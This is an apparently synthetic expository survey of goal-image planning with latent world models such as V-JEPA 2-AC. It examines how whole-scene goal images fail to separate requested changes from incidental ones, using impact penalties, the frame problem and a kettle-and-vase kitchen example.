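# Telling requested changes from accidental ones when the goal is an image of a whole scene

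## Goal images, planning with a world model, and impact penalties

A goal image shows how a whole scene should look when an agent has finished its work. For example, a person can give a robot arm a photograph of a cup on a saucer, and the robot's software searches for movements that bring the camera's view closer to the photograph. Roboticists have set tasks this way since at least 2017. The practice has spread with world models, which learn to predict what an agent will observe after a sequence of actions.

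The main attraction of a goal image is that the developer needs no reward function, the formula (or learned predictor) that scores how well an agent is doing. Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, point out that relying on rewards limits a world model to tasks for which someone has supplied them. With goal images, a new task requires only one new picture. Some tasks are also hard to score with a formula. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, mention a robot that must arrange scattered blocks into a target shape. A photograph of the finished shape is easier to provide than a measure of progress toward it.

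A goal image also specifies a task without words, which can be an advantage. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) compared their image-guided planner with π0.5, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction directly into movements. π0.5 succeeded in 53% of episodes where it had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, but in none where it had to lift an object and keep it in the air. The researchers suspect that verbs such as "lift" are rare in its training data. The largest RoboJEPA model, given a photograph of the lifted object, succeeded in 50% of lifting episodes but only 27% of pick-and-place ones. The two systems differ in training data and in how they control the arm, so the comparison is loose.

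Barbeau and colleagues call goal images precise but impractical to obtain, since the finished state has to exist somewhere before anyone can photograph it. If the scene once looked the way the sender wants it, a photograph from that time will do.

### The planning loop of V-JEPA 2-AC

A robot given a goal image needs a way to turn it into movements. The clearest example is V-JEPA 2-AC, a system from Meta that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-JEPA 2*. Its first part is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a latent. Here the latent is a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each, or about 360,000 in all. The encoder learned from more than a million hours of video, mostly from the internet, and its weights then stayed fixed. The second part is the world model, a predictor with about 300 million parameters. It takes the latent of the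 current frame, the position of the arm and a proposed movement, and predicts the latent of the next frame. It learned from less than 62 hours of video of a table-top arm, with no labels for the task or whether the arm succeeded.

Planning then goes as follows.

1. The encoder converts the current camera frame into a latent $z_k$ and the goal image into a latent $z_g$.
2. The planner samples many candidate action sequences, each $T$ steps long. An action is a small change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.
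3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the latent that should result after $T$ steps.
4. The planner scores each candidate by the L1 distance between that predicted latent and $z_g$. It takes the absolute difference at every position in the two lists and adds the differences up.
5. It keeps the best-scoring candidates, centres a new round of sampling on them, and repeats this several times. This search procedure is the cross-entropy method. The average of the final round becomes the plan.
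6. The robot executes only the first action of the plan. The camera takes a new frame and the loop starts again.

Assran and colleagues call the score an energy, and write it as

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $\hat a_{1:T}$ is the candidate action sequence, $s_k$ the current position of the arm and $P$ the predictor. The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest energy. The sender's wishes enter this formula at one place only, the latent $z_g$, and $z_g$ encodes the entire picture.

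In the robot trials, the planner drew 800 candidates per round for ten rounds and looked one step ahead, which took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. Assran and colleagues ran it on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. The planner reached a target position in every trial. It picked and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, but on the separate task of grasping the box it succeeded in only 25%. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate images before the final one, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination. RoboJEPA, which runs the same loop with predictors of up to 8 billion parameters, plans toward a single image of the end state without intermediate images.

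### How common the scheme is in late 2026

Latent world models that learn without rewards now usually plan with this loop. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists five such models that plan toward goal images, including V-JEPA 2, and Barbeau and colleagues describe the goal image as the standard way to state a task for JEPA planners (joint-embedding predictive architectures, which predict latents instead of pixels). Squared distance is more common than L1. *LaLa-World* (2026) uses it on six simulated datasets and one from a real robot. *UniJEPA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds up the distance over all the predicted steps, whereas most planners score only the last. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) applies the loop to mobile robots that drive to the place shown in a photograph, and *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*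 (2026) uses it with three-dimensional point clouds instead of camera images.

In all these variants, the search ranks candidates only by latent distance, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) states for the squared-distance version. This is the feature that matters most for the kettle and the vase below.

Some systems are exceptions. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) scores predicted motions with a geometric cost specific to each task. *PILOT* (2026) takes a written instruction and no goal image, and Barbeau and colleagues' own system also starts from language. But both convert the instruction into visual or latent subgoals and then search for actions that reach them, so they still plan toward a target scene. Assran and colleagues expect that language will often be a more natural way to give robots goals outside the laboratory.

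The scheme is still unreliable over long tasks. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found that a planner looking five steps ahead ranks actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away, while their manipulation tasks take 16 to 53 steps. Better prediction does not solve the problem. Even when they replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The planner fails because it uses distance as the score, and good actions sometimes lead away from the target first. Mylonas and Spyropoulos show the same problem with a ball that must pass through a doorway. Positions just across the wall from the goal look close to it, so the planner gets stuck there. They raised success from 54% to 98% by refitting the distance measure, without changing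 the encoder or world model.

So latent distance is an imperfect measure of progress, and researchers are working to improve it. These fixes all aim to get the agent to the pictured scene more reliably, but they don't address whether the sender wanted everything in the picture.

### Side effects and the impact penalty

A separate line of research studies side effects, which are disruptions an agent causes to its surroundings that its task does not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with two cases. In the first, an agent has to get from A to B as fast as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but only the eggs have to be broken, since the agent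 can avoid the vase and reach B slightly later. A good safeguard should therefore prevent the agent from breaking the vase but allow it to break the eggs.

A flat prohibition fails here. If the rule is that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable, the omelette is off the menu however much anyone wants it. Krakovna and colleagues charge the agent for its impact instead. At every step it receives

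$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the world has departed from a reference state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that departure counts. The reference state is the baseline. It might be the scene as the agent found it, or the scene as it would have become had the agent done nothing.

Suppose the short cut through the vase is worth 1 unit of reward, the omelette is worth 100, and breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as 5 units of impact. Any penalty weight above 0.2 makes the short cut not worth taking, and any weight below 20 leaves the omelette worth making. Between those values the agent spares the vase and breaks the eggs, as it should. The range is wide because the omelette is worth so much more than the short cut. If they were worth the same, no weight would make the agent spare the vase and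 still break the eggs.

A planner like V-JEPA 2-AC minimises a cost where Krakovna and colleagues' agent maximises a reward, so the sign flips and the penalty becomes an addition:

$$\lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1 + \lambda \cdot d(\text{predicted state};\, \text{baseline})$$

This is the goal cost plus an impact penalty, which is the impact multiplied by a penalty weight λ. V-JEPA 2-AC's energy has no such penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested theirs with agents that learn from rewards, in small grid worlds they call simplistic.

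The change of setting matters more than the change of sign. In the vase example, the reward is for reaching B, so what happens to the vase affects only the penalty, apart from the little time the agent saves by walking through it. A goal image covers the whole scene, so the goal cost also depends on the vase, whether the image shows it or shows the scene without it.

### The kettle and the vase

Experiments with goal images rarely run into accidental changes because of how researchers obtain the picture. Zholus and colleagues record a new goal photograph at the start of each real-robot episode, so that it visibly differs from the starting view only in the object the robot is to handle. In their simulated kitchens, they hide appliances near the workspace to reduce clutter. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* uses a shared benchmark in which the goal comes from the same recording as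 the start, 25 steps later. A person at home is more likely to send a picture already on their phone.

Suppose someone sends a household robot a week-old photograph of the kitchen with the kettle on its shelf. The kettle is no longer there, and the sender wants it put back. Over the same week, someone has placed a vase on the counter, a stack of post has moved, and the light has changed.

The current scene, meaning the kitchen when the robot starts, differs from the goal image in four ways: the kettle, the vase, the post and the light. Each of these is a pictured difference. The kettle is a requested change, one the sender wants the robot to make. The other three are incidental differences, which exist only because a week has passed. The sender knows this, but nothing in the photograph distinguishes the kettle from the rest.

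Putting the kettle on its shelf brings the predicted latent closer to $z_g$. Taking the vase off the counter can do so too, since the counter in the photograph has no vase on it, and a vase may fill about as much of the picture as a kettle. Removing the vase is a collateral change because nobody asked for it and the task did not need it, even though it matches the image. A better planner would not prevent this, because one that reduced the distance to zero would reproduce last week's kitchen in every respect the encoder represents.

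An impact penalty that takes the current scene as its baseline penalizes the robot for moving the vase, but also for moving the kettle. Each move lowers the goal cost and raises the penalty. The gains from the two moves may be closer in size than they were for the short cut and the omelette, so it may be unclear whether the robot should move the vase.

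## What a whole-scene image asks for and what it leaves open

### The set of pictured differences

It helps to write the comparison between the two kitchens down. Describe a scene by a list of features, such as where the kettle stands and whether there is a vase on the counter. Let $f_i(s_0)$ be the value of feature $i$ in the current scene and $f_i(s_g)$ its value in the goal image. The set of pictured differences is

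$$D = \{\, i : f_i(s_0) \neq f_i(s_g) \,\}$$

The requested changes form a subset $R$ of $D$, and the rest of $D$ is incidental. In the kitchen, $D$ has four members (kettle, vase, post and light), so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible choices of $R$. A week in a family kitchen could easily produce twenty differences, which would give more than a million possible choices.

Two people might send the same photograph to the same robot, one wanting the kettle back on its shelf and the other wanting the kettle back and the vase gone. If the current scene is also the same, a planner that works only from that scene and the photograph will treat both people alike and get it wrong for at least one of them. The information needed to tell the two requests apart has to come from outside the image, such as a word of explanation or an estimate of how likely the sender is to have meant each difference.

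*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in identifying an agent's goal. If a mouse heads for a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In general, the observer has to distinguish a goal described by the propositions $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ from one described by the same propositions plus $p_{n+1}$. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is very hard without precise definitions of the goals, and that such definitions are impractical outside toy examples. In the kitchen, $p_1$ is "the kettle is on its shelf" and $p_2$ is "there is no vase on the counter". Someone watching the mouse can at least run another trial with different cheese, but the robot has only one photograph, in which both propositions are true.

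Differences are a better guide to the goal when they come from a demonstration. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a system that watches a person do a task, compares the surroundings before and after, and represents the goal by the properties that changed. The person probably caused most of the changes in those few minutes deliberately. The kitchen photograph has no matching "before" picture, so the robot can only compare it with a room that people have been living in for a week.

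### One acceptable outcome among many

Hardly anyone who wants a kettle back on its shelf cares which way the spout points. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, a proposal for a standard test of robots that move objects around, allow for this in their definition of a task. The agent starts in a state $s_0$ and has to reach any member of $S^*$, the set of acceptable goal states. One way to define $S^*$ is by a list of conditions, such as "the plate is on the table". Every state that meets all the conditions then belongs to the set. The agent does not see $S^*$ itself. It receives a goal specification

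$$g = \phi(s_0, S^*)$$

which can be a sentence, a set of coordinates or an image, among other things. If it is an image, it shows a single state from the set.

In *Where do goals come from?*, which is about how robots could develop their own goals, Rolf and Asada (2014) similarly define a goal as an equivalence set of world states. States that differ only in irrelevant variables, such as room temperature, count as the same outcome. The agent must also be able to bring the outcome about by its own action, so a wish for a sunny day is not a goal. Recreating last week's daylight fails this requirement too, although a robot that can reach a lamp or a blind might be able to imitate it.

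Some systems treat a goal image as one example of a successful result. *PROVE* (2026), a method for judging whether a mobile robot has done its task, uses an image model to draw the finished scene, then uses the drawing to refine a list of success conditions. The prompt for that step describes the drawing as one possible outcome and rules it out as evidence. By contrast, a planner that minimises the distance to a goal image treats that image as the target.

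The state shown in an old photograph may not be acceptable, in which case it lies outside $S^*$. In the formula above, the specification depends on $s_0$, the scene in which the agent starts, but a photograph from last week cannot depend on today's scene, because the vase arrived later. The pictured kitchen suited its owner well enough at the time. To restore it now, the robot would have to remove the vase, and a sender who wanted only the kettle would object.

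Batra and colleagues describe a similar kind of goal, in which the robot first experiences a clean kitchen and later has to make it "like it was before". A single example of the goal would not be enough for the robot to learn which attributes are important, so they suggest also exposing it to scenes that are not goals.

### Too much detail and too little

Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, object that goal images "overspecify goals in unnecessary detail". They point out that an instruction to put the utensils, the napkin and the plate on the table leaves open how far the fork should be from the plate, while a photograph fixes that distance whether or not it matters. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) raises the same objection to agents that aim for one particular state. In its simulated world, such an agent would have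 to bring every object to an exact position and grow it to an exact size, whereas a sentence would only set some constraints.

How much of the detail matters depends on the task. Benchmarks show this because their designers have to define success explicitly. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, the planner's score is the same for every task, but the criteria for success differ. When the task is to carry a cube, the cube has to end up within 4 cm of its pictured position, and the robot's hand can be anywhere. When the task is to stack cubes, the hand also has to be within 2 cm of its pictured position. The researchers chose the 2 cm limit because with 4 cm many trials counted as successes before the robot had moved. Nobody could have inferred that limit from a picture of stacked cubes. Tolerances can also vary within a single scene. Batra and colleagues give the example of a book that may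 lie anywhere on a table and a flower that has to go into a narrow vase.

Images leave things out as well. Batra and colleagues point out that if an object is out of view in the goal image, there are many valid places for it. An image is also a poor way to ask for one object to be inside another, because a closed cupboard looks the same whether or not the mugs are in it. Batra and colleagues suggest using a sequence of images instead, from camera positions that the designer chooses to clear up such cases.

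A photograph doesn't show the reason for an arrangement from any angle. Suppose the picture shows a kettle on a shelf that has since come down. If the kettle was there because a toddler can reach the counter, the top of the fridge would work just as well. The counter would be wrong, even if it is nearer to the pictured position and would match the photograph more closely. But if the kettle was on the shelf because the sender needs the fridge top for something else, the fridge is the wrong choice. The robot needs to know the reason whenever it cannot reproduce the picture exactly, which in a real kitchen may be most of the time.

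These two faults help explain why researchers assess goal images so differently. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) favours them because they turn an ambiguous instruction into an explicit geometric target. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) calls them restrictive because language is a more natural way to specify many real tasks, and because a goal image may contain information that nobody has when the robot is in use. Both assessments seem right, since a goal image shows precisely where things are but not which of those positions matter.

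### Shown or not shown, wanted or unwanted

A robot can also change things that the two pictures do not distinguish. Suppose the missing kettle is in a closed cupboard, next to some glasses. The table sorts four possible changes by whether the goal image shows them and whether the sender wants them, which includes accepting them as part of the task.

| | The sender wants or accepts the change | The sender does not want the change |
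|---|---|---|
| The goal image shows the change | The kettle is on its shelf | The vase is gone from the counter |
| The goal image does not show the change | There is an empty space in the cupboard where the kettle was | A glass in the cupboard is in pieces |

Breaking the glass would be a collateral change, as would removing the vase. The empty space in the cupboard follows from moving the kettle, so it is neither requested nor collateral. The eggs in the omelette example are similar, since a photograph of the finished omelette does not show that the fridge has fewer eggs.

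The goal cost protects some objects and not others. If a fruit bowl stands in the same place in both pictures, moving it makes the scene look less like the goal image, so the goal cost discourages the robot from moving it. The goal cost doesn't protect the glass, because the closed cupboard looks the same whether or not the glass is broken. The vase is in the most danger, since removing it makes the scene look more like the goal image. The goal image shows only the finished scene, so it also leaves out any damage that the robot does and then undoes before the end.

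Batra and colleagues handle unwanted changes with a separate "do no harm" test. A robot that fails it scores zero, even if it puts every target object in the right place. A simple version checks that no object unrelated to the task has moved. A robot that reproduced last week's kitchen perfectly would score zero, because it would have moved the vase and the post. But the test only works because its designer knows which objects belong to the task. The robot would need to know this too in order to pass, and it cannot learn it from the photograph.

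### Where incidental differences come from

Many incidental differences come from the passage of time. Fruit ripens, plants grow, and washing-up liquid gets used up. *Flow as Flow* (2026) gives room tidying as a use of goal images. Someone photographs the organised room in advance, and the robot later works toward that picture. There will be more of these differences the longer the gap between the photograph and the tidying.

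Other people also cause differences, and these need more care than changes like fruit ripening because someone chose them. If another person put a vase on the counter and the robot takes it away, the robot undoes something that person wanted.

Another source is the robot's own arm. *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examines planners that compare predicted images with the goal image pixel by pixel. Because the arm covers many more pixels than a small object, the planner often chooses actions that match the arm's position in the goal image and ignores the objects it is supposed to move. Researchers usually avoid this by photographing the robot in a plausible finishing pose. Hu and colleagues instead use the arm's joint sensors and known shape to work out which pixels belong to it, and score the arm separately from the rest of the scene. Giving the arm no weight lets them use goal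 images that show no robot, or show a person in its place. The arm is an unusually easy case because the robot has sensors that report its position, but it has none for what people want, such as whether they want the vase.

Light and camera position can change the whole picture at once. Sundaresan and colleagues note that systems trained to follow goal images are vulnerable to unfamiliar lighting, object appearances and background textures. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) argues that goal images should reflect the camera of whoever sets the task, which may differ from the robot's in height and focal length. A phone at head height and a robot's camera at waist height take different pictures of a kitchen even when nothing in it has moved. But a robot that navigates by goal image has to change its view to do its task, so knowing the source of a difference is not enough to tell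 whether it is incidental.

Finally, a photograph records whatever was missing or broken when it was taken. Suppose a window pane was cracked last week and someone has since replaced it. If the goal image shows the crack, a robot that matched the image in full would have to crack the new pane.

### Cases that are hard to sort

An object may be absent from the photograph because the sender got rid of it on purpose. Suppose the sender threw a vase away two weeks ago and took the photograph a week later, and a flatmate has since retrieved the vase and put it back on the counter. The sender probably wants it gone again, so its absence from the photograph is a requested change. If the vase is instead a present that arrived yesterday, its absence is an incidental difference. The two cases can have identical photographs and identical counters, and differ only in their history. Conversely, if the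 photograph shows a toaster that the sender has since thrown away, the robot would have to search the bin to match the photograph.

The table is also limited because it goes by what the sender wants, and the flatmate wants the vase to stay. Even a robot that knew exactly which changes the sender had requested would still need a way to handle the disagreement.

If the vase is standing on the shelf in the kettle's place, the robot can't put the kettle back until it moves the vase. The sender has no wish to move the vase and may not know it is there. By the definitions used here, the vase's absence from the shelf in the photograph is an incidental difference, but moving the vase is not a collateral change, because the task requires the move. The photograph shows no vase anywhere in the kitchen, but setting it on the counter is enough for the task. The robot therefore has to take the vase off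 the shelf, as pictured, without removing it from the kitchen.

A single object can also show both requested and accidental changes. The kettle in the photograph might have its lid open because someone had just filled it. The sender wants the kettle on the shelf but doesn't care about the lid, so the list of features has to label the kettle's position and the state of its lid separately.

### The frame problem

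*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) connects side effects to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two logical rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but with $M$ actions and $N$ properties, this approach takes almost $M \times N$ extra rules.

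Logicians have more or less solved this version of the problem by formalising a default assumption that an action leaves a property as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. The encyclopedia calls this the common sense law of inertia. Krakovna and colleagues see the same difficulty in designing a reward function, because the designer would have to think of every aspect of the environment that the agent should leave alone.

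People rely on a similar default when they give instructions in words. If someone says "Put the kettle back" without mentioning the vase, the listener will assume that the vase should stay where it is. A photograph leaves no room for this default because it covers everything in view. In a way this solves the listing problem, since the photograph gives a value for every visible feature. But those values are from last week, and anything the sender wants left alone should keep the value it has today.

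A designer could still have the robot leave every feature as it is unless there is evidence that the sender wants it changed. The robot would then need a reason to count the photograph as evidence about the kettle but not about the vase, and nothing in the photograph provides one.

The default also depends on how one describes the scene. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by calling every particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was on, so that turning the fridge off changed an astronomical number of things. Planners face a more ordinary version of this problem. Among the objects in the kitchen, the kettle, the vase and the post have moved and nearly everything else has stayed put, but the change in the light may have altered almost every pixel.

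Philosophers have extended the frame problem to the wider question, still open, of how an agent can work out which facts are relevant to what it is doing. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too, and the robot may or may not need to take that into account. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the surface under the cup is now clear. The kitchen photograph does not specify the sender's purpose. Someone who sends it because they want tea cares about the kettle. Someone expecting guests may also want the post out of sight and the vase left where it is, because the flowers are for the guests.

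## How a planner prices each difference between the two scenes

Every difference between the two scenes adds to the latent distance that the planner minimises, some more than others. Here, the price of a difference is how much that distance falls when the robot removes the difference and leaves the rest of the scene alone. The planner has no other measure of how much a difference matters, whether it involves the kettle or the vase.

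### Six patches for the kettle, ten for the vase

Each of the 16 by 16 cells in V-JEPA 2-AC's latent corresponds to a patch of the image 16 pixels wide and 16 high. Since an L1 distance is a sum, it splits into one term per patch:

$$\lVert \hat z - z_g \rVert_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{256} \lVert \hat z_i - z_{g,i} \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat z$ is the predicted latent and $\hat z_i$ is the part for patch $i$. Squared distance splits in the same way. For example, Mylonas and Spyropoulos write their planner's original cost as an equally weighted average over 256 patches.

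Suppose the kettle's place on the shelf covers 6 patches, the vase covers 10, and each patch that doesn't match the photograph adds one unit. Ignoring the post and the light, the robot can finish in four ways.

| Final scene | Distance to the goal image |
|---|---|
| Kettle still missing, vase still there | 16 |
| Kettle on its shelf, vase still there | 10 |
| Kettle still missing, vase gone | 6 |
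| Kettle on its shelf, vase gone | 0 |

The sender wants the planner to deal with the kettle and leave the vase alone, but that scores worse than removing the vase and ignoring the kettle. A planner with time for only one job would remove the vase, because the penalty is 10 for the vase and 6 for the kettle. With more time, it would do both.

How much a difference counts depends partly on how large the object looks. If the camera were closer to the shelf, the kettle might cover 12 patches and would then count more than the vase. A wedding ring that belongs in a dish by the sink would cover less than one patch, though its owner may care about it more than anything else in the kitchen.

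The order also depends on the encoder. If the vase is clear glass and its patches differ from those of the bare counter by only half a unit each, its total distance drops to 5 and the kettle comes first. The choice of distance measure can also reverse the order. If every number in the kettle's patches is off by 2 and every number in the vase's by 1.5, the ratio of the kettle's total to the vase's is 12 to 15 with L1 distance, so the vase comes first. With squared distance the ratio is 24 to 22.5, so the kettle comes first.

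The distance divides exactly among patches but only roughly among objects, because V-JEPA 2's encoder is a vision transformer, a network that mixes information between patches. A kettle on the shelf therefore also changes the numbers for the wall beside it. Other models, such as LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small world model used in several of the experiments below, have no grid and turn the whole image into one vector. The effect of a difference can still be measured in these models by encoding the scene with and without it and comparing the two distances.

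### The robot's own arm

The robot's arm often adds more to the measured difference between two scenes than anything else in the image. Hu and colleagues had seen this in planners that compare pixels, and it also happens with learned encoders. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured the effect in Meta-World, a set of simulated table-top tasks. They placed the arm and the object independently, in 30 configurations per task, and compared a hand 5 cm out of place with an object just far enough from its target for the task to count as failed. With features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, the misplaced hand produced a difference 2.6 to 14 times as large as the misplaced object did in all nine tasks that involved an object. With raw pixels, the difference was 6.3 to 35 times as large.

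The robot's size explains only part of this, because its patches filled roughly half the image but accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared distance between start and goal. On average, a robot patch contributed about three times as much as a patch elsewhere in the scene.

Sakib and colleagues then replaced the planner's world model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact. The planner still failed in all 72 episodes with an object. The latents did contain the object's position, since a linear readout could locate it to within the tolerance for success, but whole-image distance gave that information too little weight.

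A photograph of the kitchen from last week probably shows no robot, so every patch the arm covers would be a mismatch. The easiest way to reduce the distance between the two images may be to move the arm out of view and leave the kettle where it is.

### Differences that no action can change

Some incidental differences are beyond the robot's reach, such as a poster that someone has hung high on the wall. Let $A$ be the patches that the robot's actions can affect and $U$ the patches they can't. For a candidate action sequence $a$, the distance is

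$$\sum_{i \in A} \lVert \hat z_i(a) - z_{g,i} \rVert_1 + \sum_{i \in U} \lVert z_i - z_{g,i} \rVert_1$$

The planner only ranks the candidates, and the second sum adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it doesn't change the ranking. The poster therefore has no effect on which candidate the planner prefers, however much of the wall it covers.

Light is harder to dismiss because it falls on the kettle's patches too. Squared distance shows what happens. Let $u$ be the change in the latent that a missing kettle causes under last week's light, and $v$ the shift that today's light adds whether or not the kettle is there. Without the kettle the latent is $u + v$ away from the goal, and with the kettle on its shelf it is $v$ away. The kettle's price is therefore

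$$\lVert u + v \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + 2\,u \cdot v$$

The light's contribution, $\lVert v \rVert^2$, has cancelled, but the last term remains. It is zero only if the change in light and the missing kettle shift the latent in orthogonal directions. If the directions partly oppose each other, the penalty for the missing kettle shrinks, and it becomes negative once $u \cdot v$ is below $-\lVert u \rVert^2 / 2$. For example, if the kettle is dark and the wall behind it is pale, today's dimmer light makes the bare wall look more like last week's kettle. If the effect is strong enough, the planner will rank the empty shelf above the shelf with the kettle on it.

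This still assumes that the light adds the same shift with and without the kettle, which would be false for a shiny kettle. The 2026 experiments suggest that encoders mix appearance with everything else quite thoroughly.

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) tested DINO-WM, a planner built on DINOv2 features, with backgrounds it had not seen in training and with moving coloured dots. In a comparison with limited training data, the planner succeeded in 48% of episodes on the original background. Relative to that rate, its success fell by an average of 48% across four new backgrounds and the moving dots, and by 75% with the dots alone.

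These backgrounds probably don't differ between the start and goal frames, though. The paper's illustration shows both frames with the same background, which suggests that the researchers altered both. If so, the background adds nothing to the distance between two otherwise correct frames, and changing it should have been harmless if the encoder kept background and ball separate. The change still did harm, presumably because an unfamiliar background also disturbs how the model encodes the ball or predicts its motion. The kitchen has a further problem because its light differs between the two frames.

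Toso and colleagues also hint at how large that problem might be. They encoded three positions of the ball on three backgrounds each and plotted the latents. Identical positions on different backgrounds lay far apart along the direction in which the latents varied most. If the current scene and the goal image had different backgrounds, a good part of the distance between their latents would come from the background.

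In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) traced one failure to the scene's appearance. In a simulated task where an arm moves a cube, they changed how the scene looked but kept the robot, the cube and the goal state the same. LeWM's ranking of actions changed and the episode failed. When they restored the original appearance for only the first planning call, from the same simulator state, the episode succeeded.

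Alrasheed and colleagues tested a case closer to that of an old photograph. One of their conditions used a goal image from a separate run of the task, and the others used subgoals from the robot's current episode. With all three encoders they tested, the robot succeeded least often when the image came from a separate run. But the subgoals were also nearer in time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in success came from incidental differences.

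### Objects that the encoder misjudges or drops

An encoder can also give the requested change itself the wrong score. In another failed episode of the cube task, Zeng and colleagues found that the planner had chosen actions that left the cube 10 cm from its goal. It had rejected a candidate that would have brought the cube to within 1.5 cm, which counts as success. They ran both in the simulator and encoded the real outcomes, so the scores did not depend on the world model's predictions. The failed outcome scored 207 and the successful one 345, where lower means closer to the goal.

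They picked this case to illustrate a common fault. LeWM's latents put physical states in the wrong order in 45.5% of the test comparisons on this task. *PhyLatent* reduces this to 32.8% with extra training objectives, one of which makes the latent predict physical quantities such as the positions of the robot and the cube. Success on the task rose from 70% to 82%. But someone has to choose which quantities to include. In a test with two rooms, the researchers included only the agent's position, and performance still fell sharply when the background or texture changed.

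Prediction can introduce errors of its own. In a third episode, the better plan scored 81 and the worse one 227 on the encoded outcomes, where lower is better, but the world model had predicted 55 for the better plan and 3 for the worse one. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that planners tend to run into such errors because they search for the candidate with the lowest predicted score, and so often choose one whose score the model has underestimated.

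An encoder may even omit the objects. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, built a benchmark called SLIM, in which a small disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. LeWM succeeds in 98% of trials on PushT, a similar task with one large block, but it succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM. A scripted controller with access to the simulator's state solved every trial in three of the four difficulty levels, so the tasks were feasible.

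The researchers traced the failure to how little of the picture changes when the robot moves. Under the same random actions, 0.37% of the frame changed per prediction step on SLIM, compared with 0.64% on PushT. An encoder that leaves out the disc and the objects therefore loses little accuracy in training, because the next frame is nearly the same as the last. Neither the disc nor the objects could be recovered from LeWM's latent, so the penalty for moving an object was close to zero wherever the object went. Doubling the objects' radius didn't help. When the researchers changed the simulation so that more of the frame responded to actions, the success rate rose from 0.5% to 53%.

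Which objects can be recovered from an encoder's latents depends on the training method. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several encoders on a version of the video game Pong, then tried to read the ball, the bats and the score from the latents. An error near 0 means a feature is fully recoverable, and an error near 1 means the latent is no better than guessing the average. With default settings, LeWM's latents contained the score (0.003) but not the ball (0.999) or the bats (1.002). After tuning, they contained the bats and most of the information about the ball. The team's own method, which also trains the encoder to capture what changes between frames, had errors of 0.005 or less for all three.

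A kitchen robot with LeWM's bias toward things that don't move might represent the wallpaper but not the kettle. With *MotionJEPA*'s more complete latent, the robot could find the kettle, but it would represent the vase equally well.

### Keeping only what the robot can control

If the robot can't change the light, a natural remedy is to remove information about the light from the latent. One way is to train the encoder with an inverse-dynamics loss, where a small extra network receives the latents of two consecutive frames and predicts the action the robot took between them. This loss requires the encoder to keep whatever reveals the action, but doesn't require it to keep the light or the weather.

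Strohm and colleagues added such a loss to LeWM, and its success rate on SLIM rose from 0.3% to 35%. Most of the gain came from the task of moving the disc itself to a zone, which the new model completed 99% of the time. It succeeded 24% and 16% of the time on the two middle levels, which involve pushing, and never on the hardest. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the actions so that the loss no longer matched what had happened.

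The filter can remove too much. In Karmann and colleagues' Pong test, an encoder that relied on inverse dynamics alone kept the bats, which the player controls, but dropped the ball and the score. The ball matters to the game even though no action moves it directly. Strohm and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a network that looks at only one step can miss parts of what an agent controls. On SLIM, the loss restored the pushed objects as well as the disc. They report this as an empirical finding that the method doesn't guarantee.

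Bisimulation is a more formal way to decide what to discard. It treats two states as equivalent if they yield the same rewards and lead to equivalent states afterwards. The version that Toso and colleagues start from turns this into a distance:

$$d(z, z') = \lvert r(z) - r(z') \rvert + \gamma \, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid z),\, P(\cdot \mid z')\big)$$

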